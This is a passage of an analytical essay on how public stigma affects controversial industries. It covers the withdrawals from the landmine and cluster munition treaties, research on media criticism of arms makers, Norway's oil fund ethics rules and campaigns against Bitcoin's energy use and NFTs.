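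On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster treaty. The landmine treaty then lost five members, all on or near Russia's border. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these five exits the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

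The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland already plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and that Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. Poland's purchase alone would equal more than a quarter of the roughly 55 million mines that the treaty's members have destroyed.

Ukraine is still a member, but in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty for the rest of the war. The treaty does not allow this, as Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) points out, and Ukraine has since made and used mines, including some dropped from drones. It had already received American mines in late 2024, and the United States has since loosened its limits on using mines.

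Tamar Gabelnick, the director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, blames part of this on Lithuania's first exit, saying that the decision had already affected the mine treaty and warning of "a wider domino effect" (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025). Lithuania may well have made leaving look more respectable, but its neighbours faced the same threat from Russia and might have left anyway.

### What remains when a state feels threatened

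The dispute over withdrawals from the anti-personnel mine convention is about whether a ban on a weapon should depend on how safe a country feels. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which had never accepted the ban. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, replied that such treaties exist mainly to govern conduct in war, so keeping them in peacetime and leaving them when threatened defeats their purpose. The Russian news outlet RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* reports both statements.

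Türk's argument is legally strong, but Stubb's strategic point is harder to answer, because disapproval of mines had not stopped Russia from using them. A government that expects an invasion may reasonably care more about what its opponent will do than about criticism from Canada or the United Nations. More than 100 Nobel laureates and at least 22 member states expressed concern about the withdrawals in 2025, but all five countries still left.

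The treaty's withdrawal rules may have encouraged countries such as Finland and Poland to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the departing country is at war. This stops a government from abandoning the ban as soon as fighting starts, and it is one reason Ukraine could not leave. If Finland or Poland had waited to see whether Russia attacked, they could have been bound by the treaty throughout a war.

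Yet the exits have not spread far from Russia. The landmine treaty still has 162 members, and 157 of them report having no stocks of anti-personnel mines. Lebanon recently joined during a conflict of its own, so a country in danger does not always reject a ban. But unexploded cluster munitions still contaminate Lebanon's land, and a country clearing up after past wars may see a ban differently from one preparing for an invasion.

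Some restraint may also survive among the countries that left. The five governments withdrew openly when they could have broken the treaty in secret, and Stubb promised that Finland would not use mines in peacetime. But that promise restricts Finland very little, since the military case for mines is about using them in war.

Casualties are also rising. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain the rise, because the first of the five countries left only in the last week of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes it largely to the civil war in Myanmar and to Syrians returning to contaminated land. Neither Myanmar nor Syria ever joined the treaty.

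## The wider arms industry and the return of investors after 2022

American peace activists in the 1930s attacked the whole arms industry, rather than one kind of weapon as the landmine campaign did. They believed that weapons makers and bankers had drawn the United States into the First World War for profit. In 1933 Dorothy Detzer of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom asked three senators for an investigation, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. The next year a bestseller by Helmuth Engelbrecht and Frank Hanighen gave the campaign its slogan, "merchants of death". The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death* describes the book as more even-tempered than its title.

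### The Nye Committee

The Senate opened its inquiry in September 1934 under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota who opposed American involvement in foreign wars. Over 18 months the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. According to the United States Senate's *Merchants of Death*, the senators found little hard evidence of a conspiracy among arms makers.

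The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) concludes that almost every American arms company it investigated had at times won foreign orders through what amounted to bribery. Salesmen also profited from fear between neighbouring countries. During a border conflict between Colombia and Peru, arms companies kept each country informed of what the other planned to buy. But the senators conceded that their evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started any war.

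In 1935 Congress passed the first of three mid-1930s neutrality acts, which banned arms sales to countries at war and set up a board to license exports. The committee did not achieve its larger goal of public ownership of the industry. The inquiry ended in early 1936, when the Senate cut off its funding after Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of withholding information from Congress before the war.

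Congress lifted the embargo in November 1939, two months after war began in Europe, and let countries at war buy American weapons for cash. From 1941 the US government supplied weapons to Britain and other allies. The committee had found that the War Department encouraged arms exports so that manufacturers would still be in business if another war came. The industry's bad reputation helped to produce the embargo law, but Americans supported it only while they thought they could stay out of the fighting.

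### What criticism does to an arms company

Researchers have measured the effects of stigma more closely for arms companies than for cigarette or cryptocurrency firms. Many arms companies are listed on stock markets, and the press attacks some far more than others, so researchers can count hostile articles and compare how the companies fared afterwards.

A company in a stigmatised industry can still avoid bad press. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, studied arms companies around the world from 1996 to 2007 and found that those active in several fields, such as missiles and airliners, drew less disapproval because critics' attention was spread more thinly. The range of a company's customers also affected disapproval, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed which of a company's fields and customers people noticed.

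An arms maker can therefore attract less criticism by buying a civilian business, without making fewer weapons. Many of the companies that Nye investigated already had civilian businesses. General Motors and General Electric were among the largest suppliers to the US Army and Navy, but most of what they made was for civilians. Vergne found that companies working in several fields were judged more neutrally, with both praise and criticism diluted.

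Other companies respond to criticism by selling part of their arms business. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) found that media attacks made such a sale more likely. Attacks on the company itself had the largest effect, followed by attacks on rivals making the same kind of weapon and then by attacks on other arms companies. Durand and Vergne suggest that firms in a stigmatised industry avoid drawing attention to being in it. A company that publicly defends its missiles reminds people that it makes them, but it can sell its missile division quietly. The effect of attacks on rivals is good evidence of stigma, because the company that sold had not done what the press was criticising.

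Criticism can also lower a company's share price. Sadri, Piazza and colleagues (2023), in *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma*, compared condemnation of arms producers in the media between 1998 and 2016 with the producers' "cumulative abnormal returns", the difference between a share's return over a short period and the return expected from the wider market's performance. Non-profits and the media did the most damage when they criticised harmful behaviour, politicians when they alleged illegal behaviour, and investors and other businesses when they objected to a company's unethical associations.

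Part of such a fall in share price may reflect expected financial losses rather than moral disapproval. If a senator accuses a company of breaking export law, investors learn that it may face a fine or lose a licence, so even a shareholder who cares only about returns would pay less for the shares. The pattern for politicians fits this explanation, but the pattern for unethical associations is harder to explain without stigma.

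### Investors and executives who resist

Investors who own more than 5% of an arms maker's rival seem to increase their stake in the arms maker after it has had a year of bad press. DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei (2025) found this tendency in *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries*, which studied 151 listed arms makers between 2000 and 2016 and 2,827 articles that criticised their military business.

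DesJardine and colleagues think the investors are protecting the rest of their holdings. In 2000 the gun maker Smith & Wesson gave in to its critics and agreed to stricter safety measures for its handguns. President Clinton said he hoped other gun makers would follow, and rivals feared that the agreement would lead to more regulation. An investor with money in several gun companies could lose more from new regulation than from Smith & Wesson's bad publicity. A larger stake gives the investor more influence over how the company responds to critics.

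The study estimates that each additional critical article leads a rival's big shareholders to buy another 0.026% of the company, or about $2.55 million of shares in a company of average size. This is usually too high for a single article, because the study used the logarithm of the number of articles. The 0.026% increase therefore corresponds to nearly tripling the number of articles, and the twentieth article in a year adds much less than the first.

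Almost all of the buying came from index investors, who hold a whole market or industry and cannot easily leave it. Criticism by politicians had a clear effect, but criticism by activists, journalists and others had no detectable effect. Companies in which these shareholders had bought more shares retreated less from the arms business over the next two years. The evidence that bad press led to share buying, which in turn led to a smaller retreat, is weaker and only just statistically significant.

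The explanation is plausible for Smith & Wesson but odd for index funds, which mostly buy the stocks in their index, so some of the purchases may have been automatic. Whatever the motive, these shareholders bought more, which counts against the expectation that bad publicity frightens shareholders away.

Bad press does not seem to hurt the chief executives of arms companies either. Sadri and Moschieri (2022), in *The Perverse Consequence of Firms' Negative Publicity in Stigmatized Industries*, followed 408 chief executives at 205 arms firms from 1998 to 2017. When a company received negative publicity, its chief executive became more likely to join the board of another arms company. The effect was stronger for executives who were less well known or had less of a reputation to begin with. Sadri and Moschieri suggest that others in the industry may take the criticism as a sign that the executive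 is one of them.

Jambai concludes in *CEOs and Negative Publicity in Stigmatized Industry* that activists might want to reconsider boycotting and targeting such firms. That goes too far, because a board seat benefits the executive but is weak evidence of whether the company lost orders or recruits. Large contracts may also lead to hostile articles about a company and make its chief executive attractive to other boards. The finding is more useful as a warning that outside disapproval may discourage people from joining an industry while making those already in it more loyal to one another.

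### Why selling a weapons business need not mean fewer weapons

Suppose a company under pressure from critics sells a factory that makes 100,000 artillery shells a year. The critics have succeeded in that the company no longer makes shells, but the buyer intends to use the factory, and the army that ordered the shells still wants them. If the buyer is another arms maker, the same workers will probably continue to make 100,000 shells a year.

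DesJardine and colleagues measured how far companies retreated from the arms business by adding up the military businesses they sold and the civilian ones they bought, then subtracting the military businesses they bought and the civilian ones they sold. If one arms company sells a $500 million missile division to another, the seller scores plus $500 million and the buyer minus $500 million, so the total across the industry is zero. Durand and Vergne's result is therefore evidence that criticism changes who owns weapons factories, but it doesn't directly show whether criticism changes how many weapons they make.

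Output can still fall if every likely buyer fears the same criticism, because the owner may then have to close the plant, or sell it so cheaply that nobody wants to build another. It can also fall if the new owner is worse at running the plant. Textron closed its cluster bomb line instead of selling it, but by then the weapon had few customers. Governments are still ordering ordinary shells and missiles, and a new owner may be less exposed to criticism than the old one. For example, an exclusion list is much less of a threat to a private company with no public shareholders.

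### How ethical funds came to avoid defence

The modern investor boycott of arms companies grew out of the Vietnam War. Davis (2025), in *Defense of Europe as a Responsible Investment*, traces it to guidelines adopted after the war by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), an American coalition of religious investors, and similar bodies in Europe. In an extract reposted by ICCR, Davis argues that the objection then spread to arms makers in general, partly because of client demand. After the Cold War, few people saw a reason to resist, especially in Europe. Davis, who supports ethical investing and co-founded the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, wants investors to reconsider.

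The European Policy Centre's *Defence of Europe as a responsible investment* (2025) explains that many funds' guidelines excluded only makers of weapons banned by treaty, such as cluster munitions and chemical weapons, while others also excluded any company associated with nuclear weapons. The broader exclusion removes much of the Western arms industry, because many of its biggest companies do some nuclear work.

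European arms companies complained that such attitudes cut them off from finance. The French research institute IRIS (2023) gives several reasons why these companies and their banks found it hard to deal with each other. They include the industry's poor reputation and the growing use of ESG criteria, but also practical problems. Weapons development is risky, banks must carry out more checks for corruption and money laundering, and many lenders know little about the business. A bank that turns down an ammunition maker because it cannot identify the final customer would have the same problem even if the industry had a good reputation.

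The complaint is not very convincing for large listed companies. Eccles, Rajgopal and Xie found that screening out sin stocks had little effect on companies' valuations or share prices, according to Institutional Investor's *Investors hope to hurt firearms and fossil fuel companies by shunning them*. Berk and van Binsbergen also calculated small effects.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, shares in the world's largest arms companies gained an average of 10 percentage points more than expected from the wider market, according to *The market dynamics of military conflict* (2026). They made no comparable gain after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, attributes the difference to how governments responded in its account of the research. European governments promised to spend much more on weapons after the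 invasion, so investors could expect years of new orders.

Investors bid up arms companies' shares while many ethical funds still refused to own them. So the companies did not need those funds' approval to become more valuable, and the later return of ethical investors cannot have caused the initial rise in share prices.

Small suppliers have a stronger case that losing lenders harms them. A family firm that machines gun parts may depend on one or two local banks and be unable to raise money by selling shares to the public. The research on coal found that companies had trouble replacing lenders who left, and the same could be true of these suppliers. A fair test would compare the loans banks offer such a firm with the loans they offer a firm making similar parts for tractors.

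### The funds come back

Most of the formal changes came three years after the invasion. In June 2025 the European Commission published guidance confirming that the EU's sustainable finance rules do not forbid investment in defence companies. It also moved to replace the loose term "controversial weapons" in its rules for climate-related indexes with a list of weapons banned by treaty. Fund managers who wanted to buy shares in a tank maker could now cite official guidance, but it did not require anyone to invest.

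Fund managers were already changing their minds. A reading list from PRI, the investor network that Davis helped to found, includes a May 2025 article on a "defence rethink" at Allianz Global Investors. An article from April reports that European investors were becoming more open to defence, but that it remained out of reach for Article 9 funds, the EU category for funds that state sustainable investment as their aim. The list also includes a paper on some shareholders' remaining concerns, such as exports to governments that abuse human rights and weapons that end up on illegal markets.

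The pensions magazine IPE reports that some asset owners have dropped all their screens on weapons, while others have introduced stricter ones. PAX and ICAN reported in 2026 that investors' holdings in nuclear weapons producers had risen, which suggests that the first group is larger.

High returns made the exclusions harder to defend to clients. Norway's state fund, which is barred from owning many of the biggest Western arms makers, calculated that its bans on particular products had cost it about 0.04 percentage points of return a year, or 3.51 percentage points in total, mainly because of weapons. Both figures can be right because small annual differences compound. For example, $100 grows to about $466 in twenty years at 8% a year, and to almost $470 at 8.04%.

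The speed of the change suggests that much of the old disapproval depended on circumstances. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave people a reason to reconsider if they had avoided arms companies because Europe seemed safe and clients preferred it, but not if they thought weapons were always wrong. Vergne found that a shock in 2001 changed what people noticed about arms makers, and the invasion seems to have done the same.

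### Norway's oil fund

Norway invests its oil and gas income abroad through the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest state investment fund. It was worth about $2.3 trillion in October 2026 and owned around 1.5% of all listed shares. Parliament set its ethical guidelines in 2004. Under the system that followed, an independent Council on Ethics recommended companies for exclusion, and the central bank, which manages the fund, decided whether to exclude them.

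The rules of Norway's sovereign wealth fund exclude makers of nuclear weapons and their key components, cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, and biological and chemical weapons, but the fund has never excluded arms companies as such. Forbes Hrvatska's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine* explains that the fund can therefore own Germany's Rheinmetall and Italy's Leonardo but not Airbus, Boeing or Lockheed Martin. By October 2026 it held 2.3% of Rheinmetall and 1.5% of Leonardo, according to Income Magazine's *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, de 2.300 de miliarde de dolari, ar putea*.

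Companies could regain the fund's investment by changing what they made. The fund once excluded the British company BAE Systems, then readmitted it after MBDA, a missile maker that BAE partly owned, stopped producing a French nuclear missile. Shephard Media's *Norway's wealth fund excludes nine groups from portfolio* reports that the fund excluded BAE again in January 2018 for other nuclear weapons work. The rule made clear what a company had to give up, but BAE evidently valued its nuclear work more than the fund's investment. The fund still applied the rule after the invasion of Ukraine, when it sold a stake of nearly 1% in General Dynamics.

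Norway's government resisted changing its policy for a surprisingly long time. In spring 2025 members of the right-wing Progress Party called it hypocritical to buy F-35 fighter jets from Lockheed Martin while forbidding the country's sovereign wealth fund to own the company's shares. In May the finance ministry rejected their proposal, and a deputy minister said it was too early for a thorough revision.

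The war in Gaza changed the politics around Norway's sovereign wealth fund more than the war in Ukraine had. In summer 2025 the fund sold its shares in several Israeli banks and in Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. It sold Caterpillar because the Israeli army was using the company's bulldozers to demolish Palestinian property. The US State Department said it was very troubled by the decision. On 4 November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical guidelines, by 85 votes to 17 according to *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* (European Pensions). IPE reports that one reason was the risk that the old rules would force the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings.

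The finance ministry then issued temporary rules. The council kept assessing companies but stopped recommending exclusions. Valori's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi e apre alle armi* reports that the fund had not excluded any company on ethical grounds since. Companies already on the exclusion list, including the nuclear weapons producers, stayed on it.

A government committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed permanent changes on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) sets out the main ones. The fund would still avoid makers of nuclear weapons, except companies based in allies of Norway that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, the United Kingdom and France). The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but could no longer recommend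 excluding them. The central bank would normally try to influence a company before selling its shares.

The Bulgarian business site Investor.bg, drawing on Reuters, counts 14 defence companies that the nuclear rule excludes, together worth about $1 trillion. One of them, Larsen & Toubro, would probably stay excluded because it is Indian. If the fund bought 1.5% of all 14, in line with its share of the world's listed companies, it would own about $15 billion of their stock, which other investors own now. On the assumptions in the earlier tobacco example, an investor with 1.5% of all capital raises an industry's cost of capital by only about 0.001 percentage points by staying away, so Norway's return would have almost no effect on the companies' finances.

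The argument is therefore mostly about principle. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, told parliament it made little sense that paying these companies large sums for weapons was considered ethical but receiving much smaller sums from them as a shareholder was not. He also points out that NATO, and so Norway, relies on nuclear weapons for its defence. ICAN (2026) replied in its submission to the committee that a country may do business with a company without also seeking to profit from it.

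Stoltenberg is right that buying fighter jets helps Lockheed Martin far more than owning its shares would. If the purpose of the exclusion was to deprive arms companies of money, Norway's defence ministry was defeating it. But ICAN's distinction is reasonable if the purpose was to avoid making money from nuclear weapons. Norway may need the jets and have no other supplier as good, whereas the fund can invest in thousands of other companies.

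The fund's example may matter more than its money. ICAN notes that other investors refer to Norway's guidelines when they write their own, and the Norwegian Red Cross warned that a change could help to normalise nuclear weapons. Both have campaigned against these weapons, so their objections are to be expected. The committee, however, warned that foreign governments increasingly see the fund's exclusions as political decisions by Norway and might retaliate.

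Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who leads the Council on Ethics, says he will stay until the government makes its final decision on the proposals and will resign if they are approved, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). He thinks the council helped keep politics out of decisions about individual companies and would become a powerless advisory group under the proposals. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and parliament is due to vote in mid-2027.

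## Cryptocurrency: campaigns over energy use and NFTs

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has no company behind it for investors to exclude in the way that Norway's fund excludes certain arms companies. People who objected to Bitcoin's energy use therefore had to put pressure on people and organisations connected with it, including a carmaker, a charity and the programmers who maintain its software.

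### Why Bitcoin uses so much electricity

Bitcoin's record of who owns what is a chain of blocks, each containing a batch of transactions. Operators called miners compete to add the next block by having their machines guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find it earns new bitcoins. This system is called proof of work. A miner with twice as many machines wins about twice as often, so miners keep adding machines as long as the rewards cover their costs. Under proof of stake, the network instead picks an operator at random, with better odds for those who have pledged more cryptocurrency as collateral, so extra machines bring no advantage. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) cites an estimate that proof of stake uses 99.95% less energy than proof of work.

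The price of bitcoin therefore largely determines how much electricity miners can afford. Miners earn 3.125 new bitcoins per block and add a block about every ten minutes, so they share about 450 new bitcoins a day. These are worth $27 million at a price of $60,000 and $54 million at $120,000. Unless campaigners can change Bitcoin's rules, they can cut its energy use only by lowering the price or by making power and sites harder to get.

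### Tesla stops taking bitcoin

In February 2021 the electric carmaker Tesla disclosed that it had bought $1.5 billion of bitcoin, and in March it began accepting bitcoin as payment for cars. Some environmentalists and investors protested, according to the BBC's *Tesla will no longer accept Bitcoin over climate concerns, says Musk*. On 12 May Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, suspended bitcoin payments, citing the growing use of fossil fuels, especially coal, to mine bitcoin.

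Bitcoin's price on one large exchange fell 16% in less than two hours, from $54,605 to $46,033, before recovering to $49,075, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Nixes Bitcoin Car Purchases*. The next day, when the price was again below $50,000, Musk called the recent trend in Bitcoin's energy use "insane".

No law required Tesla to stop accepting bitcoin. Jin and Singh (2021), in *Tesla's Musk halts use of bitcoin for car purchases*, point to the conflict with Musk's reputation as an environmentalist, and a company that sells electric cars has more to lose than most from an association with coal. Bitcoin's energy use was already well known in March, so the protests are a plausible reason why Tesla changed its mind. But Tesla only stopped taking bitcoin as payment. It still held a large stake in October, when Fortune (2021) reported that the investment had almost doubled in value. If Tesla had wanted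 nothing to do with coal-powered mining, it would probably have sold its bitcoin too.

The fall in price is also weak evidence of moral disapproval. Bitcoin had lost a famous backer, and traders may have feared that Tesla would sell. By October the price was about $62,000, higher than before the announcement, so any loss to miners was temporary.

In June Musk said Tesla would accept bitcoin again once at least half of mining ran on renewable power. No single miner could meet this condition, because it depended on the whole industry, whereas an arms company could get off a campaigner's list by closing one production line. In 2025 Cambridge researchers estimated that 52.4% of mining's electricity came from sustainable sources, and TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) asked whether people could now pay for Teslas in bitcoin again. But the 52.4% includes 9.8% from nuclear power, and renewables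 alone came to 42.6%.

### Ethereum changes its rules

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, moved from proof of work to proof of stake on 15 September 2022. Before the switch, it drew about 2.4 gigawatts, as much as a small country. It now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026). At its old rate, it would have used that much in just over three hours. The Ethereum company Consensys commissioned an estimate in 2022 that was lower, at 2.6 gigawatt-hours a year.

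Criticism probably had little to do with the decision. Ethereum's founder already had the switch to proof of stake in mind when the network started in 2015, and its developers launched a parallel chain to test it in 2020, before Tesla had bought any bitcoin. They also had a financial reason, since a proof-of-stake network does not have to cover miners' huge power bills.

Pressure may have affected the timing of the switch. The developers had postponed it several times, and both the White House and the European Commission called for cryptocurrencies to adopt proof of stake. Disapproval of energy use could have made another delay harder to defend, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

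George and colleagues found that hourly electricity use in the United States dropped by 6.8 to 16.6 gigawatt-hours as soon as Ethereum switched. A network that draws 2.4 gigawatts worldwide uses only 2.4 gigawatt-hours an hour, so unless the usual estimates of Ethereum's consumption are far too low, the drop must include something else that changed in mid-September.

George and colleagues have more convincing evidence on what the miners did next. Ethereum's miners used graphics cards, which can also mine some other coins, and the computing power behind several of those coins jumped just after the switch. They estimate that this reduced the benefit by about 30%.

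### "Change the Code"

In March 2022 Greenpeace USA, the Environmental Working Group and several smaller organisations began "Change the Code, Not the Climate", a campaign to move Bitcoin away from proof of work. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, the company behind a rival cryptocurrency, gave $5 million. The campaigners planned advertisements in the *New York Times* and *Politico*, according to Fortune (2022). ESG News' *Greenpeace, Crypto Billionaire Lobby to Change Bitcoin Code* reports that they also approached a dozen influential people and companies, some of which had invested in Bitcoin while making environmental pledges.

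Bitcoin still uses proof of work. The campaigners planned to win over about 50 firms and leading developers, an idea that Bitcoin's supporters ridiculed in CoinDesk's *Bitcoiners Scoff at Chris Larsen's $5M Campaign* (2022). Anyone can write a new version of Bitcoin's software, but users don't have to install it. If some switched and others refused, the network would split into two coins, and the old one would keep using electricity for as long as it had buyers. Even if the campaign had persuaded the 50 firms, they could have created a cleaner coin without closing down the existing one.

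Shaming works on someone who has the power to stop and would lose something by continuing. A cigarette company's board can vote to close a factory, but Bitcoin's developers, miners and holders can each truthfully say that they cannot change its rules alone. Bitcoin's miners also had a strong reason to resist because they had bought specialised machines that are of little use for anything else. Ethereum's miners, however, could use their graphics cards to mine another coin, and its holders had invested in a network whose developers had planned from the beginning to change it.

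Devers and colleagues expect a stigma to spread more readily when the accuser has high standing, but Larsen, the campaign's main funder, stood to gain if a competitor lost its appeal. This made the campaign easier to dismiss. *Bitcoin's 'Judas'* (Locke, 2022) describes how Bitcoin's supporters attacked Larsen online within days.

Mining seemed to become cleaner after 2022. The University of Cambridge reports that sustainable sources provided 37.6% of mining's electricity in a 2022 estimate and 52.4% in the 2025 study, while coal fell from 36.6% to 8.9%. The campaign might have encouraged some companies to change suppliers, but natural gas's share also grew, which suggests that cost and location mattered. The later figures come from a survey of companies representing 48% of mining, and firms with cleaner power may have been more willing to answer.

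Mining companies and their power plants do have owners, so opponents could make progress locally. In November 2022 New York's governor signed a two-year halt to new permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply proof-of-work mining on site. Local disapproval helped to produce the law, but it was narrow and let existing plants continue, as well as miners who bought power from the grid. New York had 9.8% of American mining at the end of 2021, or roughly 3.7% of the world's, and a company that wanted to expand could go to Georgia or Texas.

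### NFTs in video games

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is an entry on a blockchain that records who owns a particular digital item, such as a picture or a video game character's outfit. Owners can sell their tokens. Several video game companies announced plans to sell NFTs in 2021 and 2022, when most NFT trading still ran on Ethereum's old, energy-intensive system.

In December 2021 GSC Game World, the developer of *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2*, announced an NFT auction whose winners would have their faces scanned and put on characters in the game. Players objected immediately. The studio publicly defended the plan, then cancelled the plan about an hour later, one day after announcing it, according to Digital Trends' *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2 cancels all NFT plans*. In early 2022 Team17, the publisher of the *Worms* games, dropped its own NFT project within about a day.

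These reversals are some of the clearest effects of disapproval in any of the industries. No law had changed, and they happened within a day, too quickly for a fall in the NFT market to explain them. The studio's management could cancel the plan on its own, and its customers had not yet received the game, which was due the following April at $60. If a studio expects to sell a million copies at that price, losing one buyer in fifty costs it $1.2 million, and auctioning a few characters' faces may not have been worth that risk.

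Energy use was only one of the objections to NFTs in games. Windows Central's *STALKER 2 devs cancel NFT plans after widespread backlash* lists environmental damage as a common objection, but PC Gamer mocks the tokens as "expensive receipts" in *Stalker 2 developer cancels NFT plans following backlash*. Many players might have objected just as strongly to NFTs that used no energy.

Gamepressure's *STALKER 2 Drops NFTs After Fans Criticised the Concept* reports that Ubisoft, the designer Peter Molyneux and the makers of *Dead by Daylight* also faced very negative reactions but kept their plans. A large publisher with many games can probably withstand anger from some players for longer than a studio waiting to release one.

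### Charities that stopped taking crypto

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began accepting cryptocurrency donations in 2014. In January 2022, the longtime Wikipedia editor Molly White argued against them in *The Wikimedia Foundation's acceptance of cryptocurrency donations*. The foundation stopped accepting them that spring, after Wikipedia's volunteers asked it to. Their concerns included its environmental commitments and the risk to its reputation. The Mozilla Foundation, which backs the Firefox browser, had paused crypto donations in January after similar complaints.

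The foundation depends on unpaid editors, who could put pressure on it more easily than strangers could. It also gave up very little, since crypto had brought in $130,100 the previous year, or 0.08% of its revenue (Fortune, 2022). The decision had practically no effect on mining, because the foundation had always converted these donations to dollars immediately.

### China bans mining

Nine days after Musk's announcement, a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. The four provinces where most Chinese miners worked issued their own orders by 18 June, and officials in Yunnan and Sichuan moved to cut off miners' power. Unlike Greenpeace, the government did not need agreement from anyone in the industry. It said it wanted to reduce carbon emissions and free up electricity.

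The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by 38% in June 2021, and Chinese miners reported no activity in July and August. Rauchs (2021) found in *Geographic shift* that the United States had become the largest mining country by the end of August. The US share had been rising before the ban, while China's had fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

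By January 2022 China's reported share of bitcoin mining had recovered enough to rank second in the world. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes this to underground miners, many using small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Some had probably never stopped and had disguised their location by routing their connections through other countries, so the reported zero was too low. But the fall in the network's total computing power was real, because that figure does not depend on where miners appear to be.

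The first three columns below show Cambridge's estimates. The last comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by a mining services company that uses its own method.

| Share of world Bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
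| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

George and colleagues estimate that the ban cut China's electricity use by 0.59%, about as much as Portugal consumes. They compared the mining provinces with the rest of China, and American states that had much mining with those that didn't. Electricity use rose in the American mining states, which offset 31% of the reduction in China. For power from fossil fuels, the offset was 37%. Old coal plants in those states ran 1.8 more hours a day.

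The true offset may be larger, because the calculation covers only China and the United States and leaves out any extra power that miners used in Kazakhstan or Russia. The network's computing power had also almost recovered by the end of 2021 and reached a record in February 2022, although newer machines do more calculations per unit of electricity.

Researchers disagree about whether the ban was good for the climate. A study described by Fortune (2022) found that renewables' share of mining's electricity fell from 42% to 25%, because miners had left Chinese provinces with plentiful hydropower. But other customers could then use that hydropower, so fossil-fuel plants ran less, and George and colleagues find that fossil generation fell overall across the two countries. Their approach is the better guide to emissions because it accounts for how the power that miners gave up was used.

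### Energy use and ethical investors in 2025 and 2026

Bitcoin's electricity use has grown since the campaigns against it. Cambridge estimated the use at 138 terawatt-hours a year in June 2024, about 0.5% of the world's consumption. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of about 190 terawatt-hours a year for December 2025. Estimated emissions rose more slowly, from 40 to 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, as the low-carbon share of the electricity reached 59.4%.

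Consumption has probably fallen since then, because the price of bitcoin dropped by about half between October 2025 and the middle of 2026. Philpot reports that computing power was roughly 12% below its December peak and attributes the decline mainly to low prices, not policy. Miners who already own efficient machines can keep running them as long as the machines earn more than their electricity costs, so energy use falls slowly even after a very large drop in price.

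Ethical investors therefore have a different kind of influence over bitcoin than over tobacco. An investor who refuses to buy bitcoin slightly lowers demand and so the price, which directly reduces miners' income, whereas a cigarette company's income does not depend on its share price. But if halving the price of bitcoin cut computing power by only about an eighth within months, a few pension funds avoiding it would make little difference to mining.

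Companies that want ethical investors' money now make different arguments for the two largest cryptocurrencies. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum News* (2026) argues that Ethereum easily meets the energy standards in ESG screens. Bitcoin is harder to defend. The investment firm 21shares, which sells Bitcoin funds, stresses mining's use of low-carbon power in *Myth* and estimates that banking uses more electricity than Bitcoin, while conceding that banks serve billions of people. These are sales arguments, and they don't show that ESG investors have changed their minds. 21shares still answers the energy objection, which suggests that some of its customers still raise it.

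Public concern has meanwhile moved towards AI. *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that AI has caught up with Bitcoin in electricity use. About 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey were already using some of their power for AI or similar computing, and more than 40% of the rest were definitely exploring it. A site that switches from mining to AI may still use as much electricity as before.

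## Cryptocurrency: closed bank accounts and the political reversal

A crypto exchange takes in dollars from customers and pays staff, rent and taxes in dollars, so it needs an ordinary bank account. From 2022, some American crypto companies struggled to get or keep one. Refusing a lawful customer an account, or closing an existing one, is now called debanking. The industry blamed the government and spent heavily on elections, and in 2025 a friendlier administration began to rewrite the rules.

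### How a bank comes to drop a lawful customer

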